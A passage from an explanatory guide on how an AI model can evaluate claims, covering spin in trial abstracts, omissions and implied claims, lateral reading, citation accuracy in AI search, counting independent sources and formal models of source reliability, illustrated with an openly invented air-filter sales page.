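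A story about deaths after vaccination is hard to judge if it leaves out the denominator, the total number of people vaccinated. Suppose 10 million people receive a harmless vaccine, and one in 100,000 people like them dies in any two-week period. About 100 of them will die within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. A report of one such death is weak evidence against the vaccine, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because there would be deaths to report whether or not the vaccine was dangerous.

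In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much harm stories like this did. They ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine stories changed their intention to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links on Facebook, which had about 233 million users in the US.

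According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre that reported on the study, the links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that encouraged doubts about vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. A flagged link lowered it more each time someone saw it, but few people saw one. The Tribune article alone reached more than 50 million users, and people viewed it over six times as often as all the flagged links combined.

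Vaccine stories reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated to the extent that their headlines implied a danger to health, according to MIT Sloan's (2024) account of the research. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* roughly estimates that 3 million people stayed unvaccinated as a result, though that depends on how closely people's behaviour follows their stated intentions. The 46-fold difference is also not between purely true and purely false stories, because some unflagged links may have contained errors that no fact-checker had examined.

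### Results stretched beyond the evidence

An author can report a result accurately and then describe it as if it showed more. Medical researchers call this spin when it exaggerates the benefits of a treatment. One study looked at trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain the difference between treatments. About 60% of the abstracts contained spin.

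Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin affects language models. They used abstracts with spin from 30 cancer trials with non-significant main results. Another team had already rewritten each abstract to remove the spin. For example, one original abstract concludes that "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B", while the rewritten version concludes that A was not more effective.

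The researchers asked 22 models whether each abstract contained spin. The models' average accuracy was 67%; guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, but some models gave the same answer for every abstract. Separately, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 points for human experts in the earlier study. Even models that were good at detecting spin gave inflated ratings when nobody asked them to look for it.

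The rewritten abstracts sometimes restored results that the spun ones had left out, so the models were probably responding to facts as well as wording. But experts in the earlier study read the same abstracts, and those given a spun version rated the treatment only slightly higher than those given a rewritten one.

Spin also carried over into simplified summaries. The 22 models summarised the abstracts in language suitable for a ten-year-old, and three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had contained spin. A parent who asked an assistant for a simple explanation of a trial could get the exaggeration without the technical details that might have exposed it.

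The effect fell from 3.38 points to 1.14 when a model was asked to look for spin before rating the treatment. It fell less, to 1.94, when the model was told whether the abstract contained spin. The remedy was weaker in a second test with 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. In that test, giving models their own earlier verdict on whether an abstract contained spin did not change their ratings. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current assistants. Even so, an assistant should look for exaggeration before it forms an opinion of the product.

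### Facts left out

News headlines are convenient for studying omission because the full article shows what is missing. In *What's Left Unsaid*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 news previews, each made up of a headline and an image. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, described what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and from the whole article. The models labelled a preview misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially, and the researchers kept only cases on which both models agreed. For instance, one preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers, but the article is mostly about public concern that the operations are hurting ordinary immigrants.

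In 67% of the misleading previews, the main problem was missing background or conditions. False suggestions about cause or timing were much less common, as were exaggerations of how widespread something was. This gives an assistant a good reason to ask under what conditions any striking result holds.

A sales page has no fuller version to compare it with. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem by comparing a news story with others on the same topic from the previous few days. Anything the other stories mention and this one doesn't is a possible omission. Adding such comparisons to existing misinformation detectors raised their F1 scores by 5.4% on average. An assistant could likewise compare Fernhill's page with pages for other classroom filters and notice if most of them state a price and Fernhill's doesn't.

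But a text can include every unfavourable fact and still be slanted, so an assistant can't assume that a page is balanced because it mentions some drawbacks. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about each of 160 decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an organisation with a goal, such as increasing sales. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. It mainly led them to put favourable facts earlier and choose more flattering words, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. The models may have rarely left facts out because they had only six to fit in. A company that writes its own page has far more to choose from.

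### Writing the implied claims out

An assistant can find implied claims and omissions with this procedure:

1. Ask what a trusting reader would conclude from each statement, and from neighbouring statements together. Write each conclusion as a full sentence.
2. Check whether the author could deny the conclusion without contradicting the text. If not, it is a stated claim and belongs in the main list.
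3. Ask which fact an informed opponent would add. For a filter, the opponent might be an engineer at a rival company or a head teacher who tried the product and returned it.
4. Keep the fact if it could change the reader's decision, and record it as a question to investigate.

Writing out the implied conclusion helps because an assistant can look for evidence on a specific claim but not on a vague impression. An exact description of the problem also makes it easier to fix. When Li and colleagues asked models to rewrite misleading headlines and explained what each headline left out, the models removed the false impression in 82% to 95% of cases. The success rate fell to 17% when the researchers said only that the headline was misleading.

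After writing out a conclusion, the assistant can check whether any statement in the document directly supports it. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that warned models when no single post directly supported a conclusion. The warnings improved four models' accuracy in deciding which claims to accept by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. A conclusion without direct support may still be right, because sound reasoning often combines several facts, but the assistant should examine the step that connects them.

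The assistant imagines the opponent in step 3, so it should not treat the opponent's claims as facts until it finds evidence for them. For example, if the imagined opponent is a rival engineer who objects that the filter performs badly in real classrooms, the assistant should record the question "How does the filter perform in real classrooms?" instead of the objection.

### Reading too much into a text

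A reader who looks for hidden meanings can find ones that aren't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that accounts of implied meaning like Grice's predict implicatures that nobody would draw, and that they can leave it unclear which of several implicatures is right.

Fernhill's laboratory result shows how this could happen. A trusting reader takes it to mean that the filter works equally well in classrooms. A suspicious reader assumes that Fernhill would have reported good classroom results if it had any, and concludes that it tested the filter in classrooms and is hiding a failure. Both readers go beyond the text. The trusting reader's conclusion belongs in the list of implied claims because many buyers would share it. The suspicious reader has no evidence for the accusation, since Fernhill may never have run such a test.

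Models can also be too suspicious. Li and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The table shows how often some of these models correctly identified misleading previews and how often they wrongly flagged harmless ones.

| Model | Misleading previews identified | Harmless previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
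| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |
| Li and colleagues' own model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 16% |

With reasoning, the small model gave many more correct warnings but also many more false ones, while the large model's additional warnings were all false. Li and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, in which a model treats a minor, harmless gap as a sign of deception.

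Half of the previews in the test were misleading. The share is probably lower outside the test, which makes false alarms matter more. If only 100 out of 1,000 previews were misleading, the large reasoning model would correctly flag 76 of them, but it would also flag 171 of the 900 harmless ones. About 69% of its warnings would then be wrong, compared with about 32% for the large ordinary model.

An assistant can reduce this risk by pointing to the words that imply each claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would draw the same conclusion. It should also check the rest of the document for statements that cancel the implication, such as "these results are from a sealed chamber and will be lower in classrooms." It should describe what readers may conclude without claiming to know what the author intended. Every text leaves out many facts, so an omission deserves attention only if the missing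 fact could change the decision.

### What Fernhill implies

The procedure produces three implied claims from the invented page:

| | Implied claim | What suggests it | What an informed opponent would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The filter removes about 95% of fine particles from a classroom in use. | Statement 2, on a page that sells classroom filters | What did tests in occupied classrooms find? |
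| B | The filter caused absences to fall by 30%. | Statement 3 | What happened at similar schools without the filter? |
| C | Pupils will learn more if their school buys the filter. | Statements 1 and 4 together | Has anyone compared learning with and without the filter? |

Claim A could be false even though the laboratory result is accurate. Suppose the chamber is as big as a classroom and the filter cleans 4.5 times the room's volume of air every hour. If no new particles enter and the air mixes evenly, the share of particles left after t hours is e^(−4.5t), which falls to 5% after about 40 minutes, matching the advertised 95% removal. Now suppose open doors and windows replace the classroom's air with polluted outdoor air three times an hour. The particle level settles when particles enter as fast as they leave, at 3 ÷ (3 + 4.5), or 40%, of the outdoor level. The same filter now removes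 only 60%. These numbers are made up, but a filter does remove a smaller share of particles in an open room than in a sealed one, and a school would need to know how much smaller.

Claim B lacks a comparison with similar schools without the filter. If absences at those schools also fell by 28%, perhaps because a flu season had ended, the filter would explain very little of the 30% drop. Schools may also be most likely to buy a filter after an unusually bad winter, in which case absences would probably have returned towards normal anyway. Or they may have improved cleaning and ventilation at the same time. The page doesn't include the information needed to tell these explanations apart.

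Claim C depends on an inference from two findings. The cited studies link pollution to test scores, and laboratory tests showed that the filter removes particles, so a reader may conclude that the filter improves learning. But pollution may not be what lowers the scores, since schools in polluted areas may also be poorer, and the filter may not clean a real classroom enough to affect learning.

Fernhill's page leaves out the filter's price and any comparison with rival filters, but nothing on it implies that the filter is cheap or that it outperforms its competitors. A school still needs this information before it orders, so the assistant should also ask what the filter costs and how other filters perform in the same test.

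## Checking claims against evidence outside the document

The assistant now has a list of the claims the Fernhill page states and three that it implies. To find out which are true, the assistant needs evidence that Fernhill didn't write.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers quickly leave an unfamiliar web page and open new tabs to look up who runs the site and what others have written about it. Researchers call this lateral reading. Vertical readers stay on the page and judge it by its design, tone and references.

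Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. One task was to compare articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Many historians thought both were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

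Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute.

| Group | Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | Average time before leaving its page | Traced minimumwage.com to the firm |
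|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 32 seconds | 100% |
| Historians | 0.7 | 88 seconds | 60% |
| Students | 0.16 | 100 seconds | 40% |

The times leave out two historians and nine students who never left the College's page. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article and took citations of scientific journals as a sign that they could trust it.

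The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. Lateral reading is also limited. It can show that lobbyists wrote an article about wages in Denmark, but the wage figures may still be correct, so an assistant has to check them separately.

Language models can attempt lateral reading too. *ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) describes an early tool that used OpenAI's models and Bing to suggest questions about a page and answer them with sources. In 2025, TREC, a long-running series of contests for search technology, ran a competition on this task called DRAGUN. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes how human assessors researched 30 news articles on the open web and wrote down what a reader should know about each, such as who owns the outlet. Eight teams then submitted systems that wrote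 a 250-word report on every article.

The reports left out most of what the assessors wanted. They fully gave an expected answer in 5% of cases and partly gave it in 8%, but contradicted it in less than 1%. The task was hard to complete because each report had to fit an average of 18 expected answers into 250 words, and the systems could search only a fixed collection of pages. At least one team also chose a small model to save money, according to *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), so the best current models might do much better.

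### Following a citation to its origin

References impressed the historians, but a reference is useful only to someone who opens it. An assistant should ask three things about each one:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say this?
3. Does it cover this case?

Checking that references exist is necessary because models sometimes invent them, but it doesn't catch much. *BizSage* (2026) reports an audit of citations in literature surveys written by AI research systems. One system, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields.

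To check whether a source says what a writer claims it says, the assistant has to find the passage and read the text around it. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, complained that the American College of Pediatricians had taken language from one of his books out of context. Anyone who checked only that the book existed would have missed this. If the cited page relies on another, the assistant should follow the citations back to whoever made the measurement or saw the event.

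A source can also be real and accurately quoted but concern a different place, period or group of people from the claim it is cited for. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. One summary stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but cited a page that gave that time for the 2025 ceremony.

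On Fernhill's invented page, the link to the laboratory report passes all three checks for the claim about the sealed chamber. It fails the third check for the implied claim about classrooms, because the laboratory never tested a classroom.

### How often citations in AI answers hold up

An assistant that checks Fernhill's page will probably use AI search, and its user will read an AI-written answer with links. Both need to know how far to trust such links.

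Xu and colleagues collected about 7,500 of Google's summaries in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims. In most of these cases the pages didn't address the claim, and in the rest they contradicted it or each other. The true rate could be lower, because the researchers didn't read cited social media posts, which may have supported some claims. It could also be higher, because they counted loosely supported claims, including the one about the Oscars, as supported.

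Claims that cited more credible websites were not noticeably better supported (the correlation was only about 0.05). A link to a respected newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper reported what is in the summary.

Citations were less reliable in longer research reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of links whose page supported the attached sentence ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

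These results are not directly comparable with those for Google, because Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that a summary cited, typically about eight, while Onweller and colleagues judged each sentence against its own link. Onweller and colleagues also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link, which the model may not have intended. Results from other tests also vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark on which systems scored between 78% and 94% for citation accuracy, and another on which the best system scored 65%.

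The New York Times published a more alarming figure for Google. More than half of the accurate answers in AI Overviews linked to pages that did not completely support them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, attributes the analysis to the start-up Oumi. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". The Times figure could be consistent with the 11% that Xu and colleagues found, because it counts whole answers rather than individual claims. The summaries in their study contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89^13). Unsupported claims probably cluster in the same summaries, which would make the real share smaller.

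An AI search engine's link to a page doesn't show that the page is reliable either. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reviews research on how to write pages that these engines will cite. It finds good evidence that relevance to the user's question helps, and fairly good evidence that easily extracted figures and comparisons do. A sales page can have all of these. Thomas Germain's invented hot dog ranking showed that chatbots will sometimes repeat a self-promotional page outright. In August 2026, PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* described a company's audit of what OpenAI's system said about the businesses it recommended. The auditors confirmed 60% of the claims in recommendations with a citation and 53% of those in recommendations without one. The group without citations had only 58 claims, so this small difference may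 be due to chance.

### Ten pages that repeat one press release

Suppose Fernhill puts its 30% figure in a press release and ten education websites publish it without checking attendance records. A search will then find ten pages with the same figure, but if Fernhill is wrong, all ten are wrong too.

If a report of a 30% fall is twice as likely when the fall happened as when it didn't, ten independent reports multiply the odds that it happened by 2^10, or 1,024. Ten websites copying one press release multiply the odds by only 2. Once the assistant has counted the press release, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the websites would have published it whether or not it was true. Repetition can sway language models, so an assistant should deliberately count independent sources instead of pages.

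Several clues suggest that pages share an origin:

- They contain the same unusual phrase, quotation or mistake.
- They give the same figure and leave out the same details, such as the number of schools.
- Their links lead to the same page, or they have no links and appeared within days of a press release.
- The same company owns or funds them, as with minimumwage.com and the Employment Policies Institute.

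When one organisation dominates the search results, a reader can easily miss that they share an origin. A historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study tried to look up minimumwage.com, but typed the name with a space and got a full page of results from the organisation under investigation.

AI search can further hide where a claim came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. Asking several assistants may not help much, because two that agree may have used the same page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and found that their citations were concentrated on some websites.

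A page that repeats a claim adds evidence if its author checked any part of it. For example, an article that repeats a press release about school attendance would count as separate evidence if the reporter had phoned the schools and seen their attendance records.

### When searching helps and when it misleads

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, a Stanford-led team (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much outside evidence helps models check political claims. Fifteen models had to match the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside evidence, OpenAI's o3-mini had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the six ratings) of 0.27. Its score rose to 0.90 when the researchers gave it the six most relevant summaries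 from a database of PolitiFact articles. GPT-4o scored 0.26 without outside evidence and 0.76 with ordinary web search.

The improvement is real, but the test was easier than it sounds. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim in question was among the six 98% of the time. A model could succeed by finding the matching claim and copying the rating. Because the experiment required little reasoning about evidence, it can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models are limited mainly by their access to information and not by their reasoning. It does show that an assistant should look for an existing fact-check before it starts its own.

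Nobody has fact-checked Fernhill's absence figure, and the models handled that kind of gap poorly. When the right summary was missing, they often gave a rating even though they could answer "Not enough information". All of them date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do this less often.

Almost 99% of the sources cited by search-enabled GPT models were generally credible, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The sources leaned to the political left, even when the researchers left out PolitiFact, the most cited one. The researchers measured a site's leaning by which party's supporters shared it on Twitter, so the result describes its audience and doesn't show that its reporting is slanted. The cause could be the models, the search engine or a link between accuracy and political leaning among websites.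 On a politically disputed claim, an assistant can reduce the risk of one-sided sourcing by also looking for reliable sources that the other side reads.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, Nature, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news. The participants were Americans judging recent articles. In the first experiment, encouraging a randomly chosen group to search before judging raised the share of false or misleading articles they rated true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article false, 17.6% switched to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to false.

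One reason is that reliable outlets often ignore a false story while unreliable ones copy it from each other. Researchers call the result a data void, a topic on which a search finds little credible information. In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's Google results. Searching increased belief in false stories among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result.

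Searches don't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 viewers rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online. Plenty of reliable information about the pandemic was available, which may have helped, but Aslett and colleagues still found the harmful effect with articles about COVID-19.

The wording of a search affects what it finds. When people in the fifth experiment searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. The gap was still large (57% and 18%) when the researchers excluded the article itself from the results. One article warned of an "engineered famine", and 63% of searches that used this phrase returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

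An assistant should therefore search in its own neutral words. To check Fernhill's third statement, it could search for "classroom air filters school absence trial". Searching for the statement itself would mostly find Fernhill's page and copies of it.

### What to check first and when to stop

The DRAGUN assessors gave a question 4 points if its answer might change a reader's view of the article, 2 if it provided useful context and 1 if it provided background. An assistant can similarly start by checking claims that are both important to the user's decision and in doubt.

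For a school that wants fewer absences, the assistant should first check the 30% figure, because it is the main reason to buy the filter and has no source. It should then check how the filter performs in real classrooms. It can also open the laboratory report, since that takes only a moment. The link between pollution and test scores can wait, because it would support buying any filter that works.

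More searching does not always produce a better answer. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, two models could make while writing a report. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the reports' sentences.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

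The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Models with more searches may also have written longer reports with more difficult claims, which would explain part of it. Either way, an assistant can limit the problem by checking one claim at a time and saving the passage that supports its verdict before moving on.

The assistant can stop searching when it reaches an original record that settles the claim. It should also stop when new results keep leading back to the same original sources, or when nothing it is likely to find would change the user's decision. The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study visited only about six sites before concluding that minimumwage.com represented corporate interests.

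### Four possible outcomes

Each check should end in one of four outcomes:

- **Supported:** good evidence covers the claim and agrees with it.
- **Contradicted:** good evidence covers the claim and disagrees with it.
- **No evidence found:** evidence could settle the claim, but the search didn't find any.
- **Not checkable:** the wording is too vague for evidence to settle, or the statement is a value judgement.

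When sources conflict, the assistant should first check whether they are referring to the same thing. Xu and colleagues found one source that dated the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another that dated it to 2024. Both could be right if the film opened in cinemas in 2023 and became available online in 2024. If a real conflict remains, the assistant should accept the claim that the better evidence supports and mention the disagreement.

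People often confuse "no evidence found" with "contradicted". PPC Land points out that an audit can't call a business's certification false just because no accessible page documents it. A failed search counts against a claim only when the search should have found evidence if the claim were true. If a country publishes a complete register of licensed electricians, for example, a missing name is good evidence that the person has no licence.

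The table applies the four outcomes to the invented Fernhill page. The letters mark the implied claims.

| | Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Fine-particle pollution is associated with lower test scores. | Supported | Published studies report the association. |
| 1b | The studies that Fernhill cites report this. | Supported | The studies exist and say so. |
| 2a | The laboratory's report gives the 95% figure. | Supported | The linked report contains it. |
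| 2b | The filter removed 95% of fine particles in the chamber. | Supported | The report describes a sound test. |
| 2c | The laboratory is independent of Fernhill. | Supported | Public records show no shared ownership or unusual payments. |
| 3a | Some schools have installed the filter. | No evidence found | Fernhill names no schools, and a search finds none. |
| 3b | Absences at those schools fell by 30%. | No evidence found | No attendance records are available. |
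| 4a | Pupils learn less every term without the filter. | Not checkable | Fernhill doesn't say how much less or by what measure. |
| 4b | Schools should not wait to buy the filter. | Not checkable | This is partly a judgement about priorities. |
| A | The filter removes about 95% of fine particles from a classroom in use. | No evidence found | The laboratory tested only a sealed chamber. |
| B | The filter caused the fall in absences. | No evidence found | There is no comparison with similar schools. |
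| C | Pupils will learn more if their school buys the filter. | No evidence found | No study has measured learning with and without it. |

Some of these outcomes could easily change if the head teacher asked Fernhill which schools use the filter and then asked those schools for their attendance figures.

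## Judging how reliable the source is

After the checks, the assistant still has only Fernhill's word, on its invented page, that some schools installed the filter and that absences there fell by 30%. How much weight the assistant should give it depends on Fernhill's source reliability, meaning how often Fernhill is right about matters of this kind.

### Rating the source and the statement separately

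A source's general reliability doesn't determine whether a particular statement is true, so intelligence services have long judged the two separately. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO has adopted, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the statement.

| Letter | Source | Number | Statement |
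|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A trusted informant with a far-fetched story might get A5, and an unreliable one whose story others have confirmed would get E1. The worst marks are E and 5. An officer gives F or 6 when there is too little information to judge, so a source that nobody has used before gets an F.

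People may not keep the two ratings apart. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course to estimate how likely a report with a given letter was to have each number. The Army's manual told officers to rate the two independently, but only about a quarter of the captains treated them as independent. The rest expected a good letter to come with a good number. Samet also describes an earlier field exercise in which 87% of ratings were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and B2 alone accounted for 74%.

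The captains were partly right, because reliable sources are accurate more often and their reports should get better numbers on average. But an officer who writes B2 almost every time is giving the same judgement twice, and the code is most useful when the two ratings differ.

The captains also disagreed widely about what probability the same rating implied. Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single probability that takes the source's record into account. A probability is clearer, but an assistant that keeps only the final number can't tell the user whether it is low because the source is unreliable or because the statement is implausible. The assistant should record both judgements before combining them.

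### A witness who may know nothing

Probability theory offers a way to combine the two. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a witness, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with a later model by Erik Olsson.

Bovens and Hartmann assume that there are two types of witness. A reliable witness always tells the truth. An unreliable witness answers without regard to the truth, like someone tossing a coin, and asserts the claim with probability a. The listener doesn't know which type they have met. Let h be the prior probability of the claim and r the prior probability that the witness is reliable. After the witness asserts the claim, the two posteriors are:

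Claim is true = h × (r + (1 − r) × a) ÷ (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

Witness is reliable = h × r ÷ (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

Suppose a tourist asks a stranger about the town and sets both r and a at 50%. The table shows how each of four statements affects the tourist's beliefs.

| The stranger's statement | Claim, before | Claim, after | Stranger is reliable, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens on Saturdays. | 80% | 92% | 62% |
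| The bridge is older than the church. | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| The mayor used to be an acrobat. | 10% | 25% | 17% |
| A bear lives in the town hall. | 1% | 3% | 2% |

Every claim becomes more likely once a source has made it, but surprising claims also lower trust in the source. A reliable source would assert a claim only if it were true, which has prior probability h, while an unreliable one would assert it with probability a. The assertion therefore multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h ÷ a, so trust falls whenever h is less than a.

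An improbable claim doesn't always lower trust in its source. Suppose the stranger says that a particular ticket won a lottery with 10,000 tickets. The prior probability that this ticket won is 1 in 10,000, but an unreliable witness picking at random would also name it only once in 10,000 times. Trust in the stranger therefore stays at 50%, and the probability that the ticket won rises from 0.01% to about 50%.

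An assistant should therefore ask how likely an unreliable source would be to make a given claim. An unreliable seller is very likely to make flattering claims on a sales page, because the seller gains from them whether or not they are true. If the probability that an unreliable seller would make the claim (a) is 100% instead of 50%, and the probability that the seller is reliable (r) is still 50%, the likelihood ratio of the seller's statement falls from 3 to 2.

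Other witnesses can restore trust in the first one. If a second, third and fourth stranger independently tell the tourist about the acrobat mayor, the tourist's confidence in the claim rises from 25% to 50%, then 75%, then 90%. Trust in the first stranger recovers from 17% to 33%, then 50%, then 60%. Madsen, whose research compares people's judgements with this model, calls this fall and recovery U-shaped. In experiments, people's trust in a source followed a similar path, and dropped again when they learned that the sources had all been taught the same school of thought.

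Most real sources are neither perfect nor random. In Olsson's model, the listener spreads belief over every possible reliability x, from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (no better than a coin) to 1 (always right). A report multiplies the odds of the claim by M ÷ (1 − M), where M is the average of that distribution. The listener then reweights each possible reliability in proportion to

x × h + (1 − x) × (1 − h)

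which is the probability that such a source would have made the report. Suppose the tourist thinks that the stranger is right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, with each equally likely, so that M is 70%. The story about the mayor rises from 10% to 21%, and the stranger's average reliability falls from 70% to 64%. Olsson's model also allows for a habitual liar. If M is below 0.5, a report counts against the claim.

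Both models have the weakness that the listener uses a source's claims to judge how reliable it is, then uses that judgment to decide whether to believe the claims. Someone who wrongly believes that vaccines cause autism will lower their trust in a doctor who denies it. Merdes and colleagues simulated both models and concluded that neither solves this problem. Some of the evidence about a source's reliability has to come from outside the claims being judged. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) consider several ways to get good evidence from a doubtful instrument. One is to calibrate it, for example by weighing an object of known weight on a scale. An assistant can check a source in a similar way by looking up earlier claims it made that someone has since checked.

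### Ratings of news sites

Many news sites have already been rated for reliability. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, publishes reports on almost 7,000 media organisations, and several other groups also rate outlets. Lin and colleagues (2023) combined a number of these ratings into one score per site. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a first principal component, the weighted combination of the ratings that captures the most variation between sites. The raters used different methods but broadly agreed about the sites they had in common, which suggests they were measuring something real.

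That agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right, because raters may share the same standards and blind spots. A reader who distrusts all of them also has no reason to trust their average. Schlichtkrull (2024) warns in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* that reports from Media Bias/Fact Check may be biased or incomplete.

A single score per site also ignores the topic. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com is a better source on drugs than on films, but nobody has published ratings by topic on a large scale. The type of source can mislead in the same way. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) mentions a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored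 Pravda.

Language models have learned something like these ratings in training. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight outlets, from Reuters to the National Enquirer. In the model they studied most closely, trust in the outlets correlated at 0.88 with the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only eight outlets, and the model clearly overrated the Daily Mail.

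Liao and Cao wrote well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the same story and found that the outlet's name influenced the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. The model still rated a badly sourced article as credible when it appeared under a respected name. A site's rating is useful when an assistant knows little else about a claim, but it should count for less once the assistant can read the evidence.

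### Do models trust reliable sources more?

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this directly in a study published in July 2026, with 13 models and about 670,000 trials. In each trial, a model first answered a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans in 1973 viewed God as a judge. The researchers then told it that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked what it thought now. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

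The researchers chose 132 real news sites that varied in popularity and reliability, and took the reliability scores from the composite by Lin and colleagues. They assigned true and false figures to sites regardless of reliability, so they could measure the effects of source and accuracy separately.

The two main measures are both rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

- Source discernment is the correlation between how far a model moves its answer and how reliable the source is.
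- Truth discernment is the correlation between how far a model moves its answer and how much the claim would improve it.

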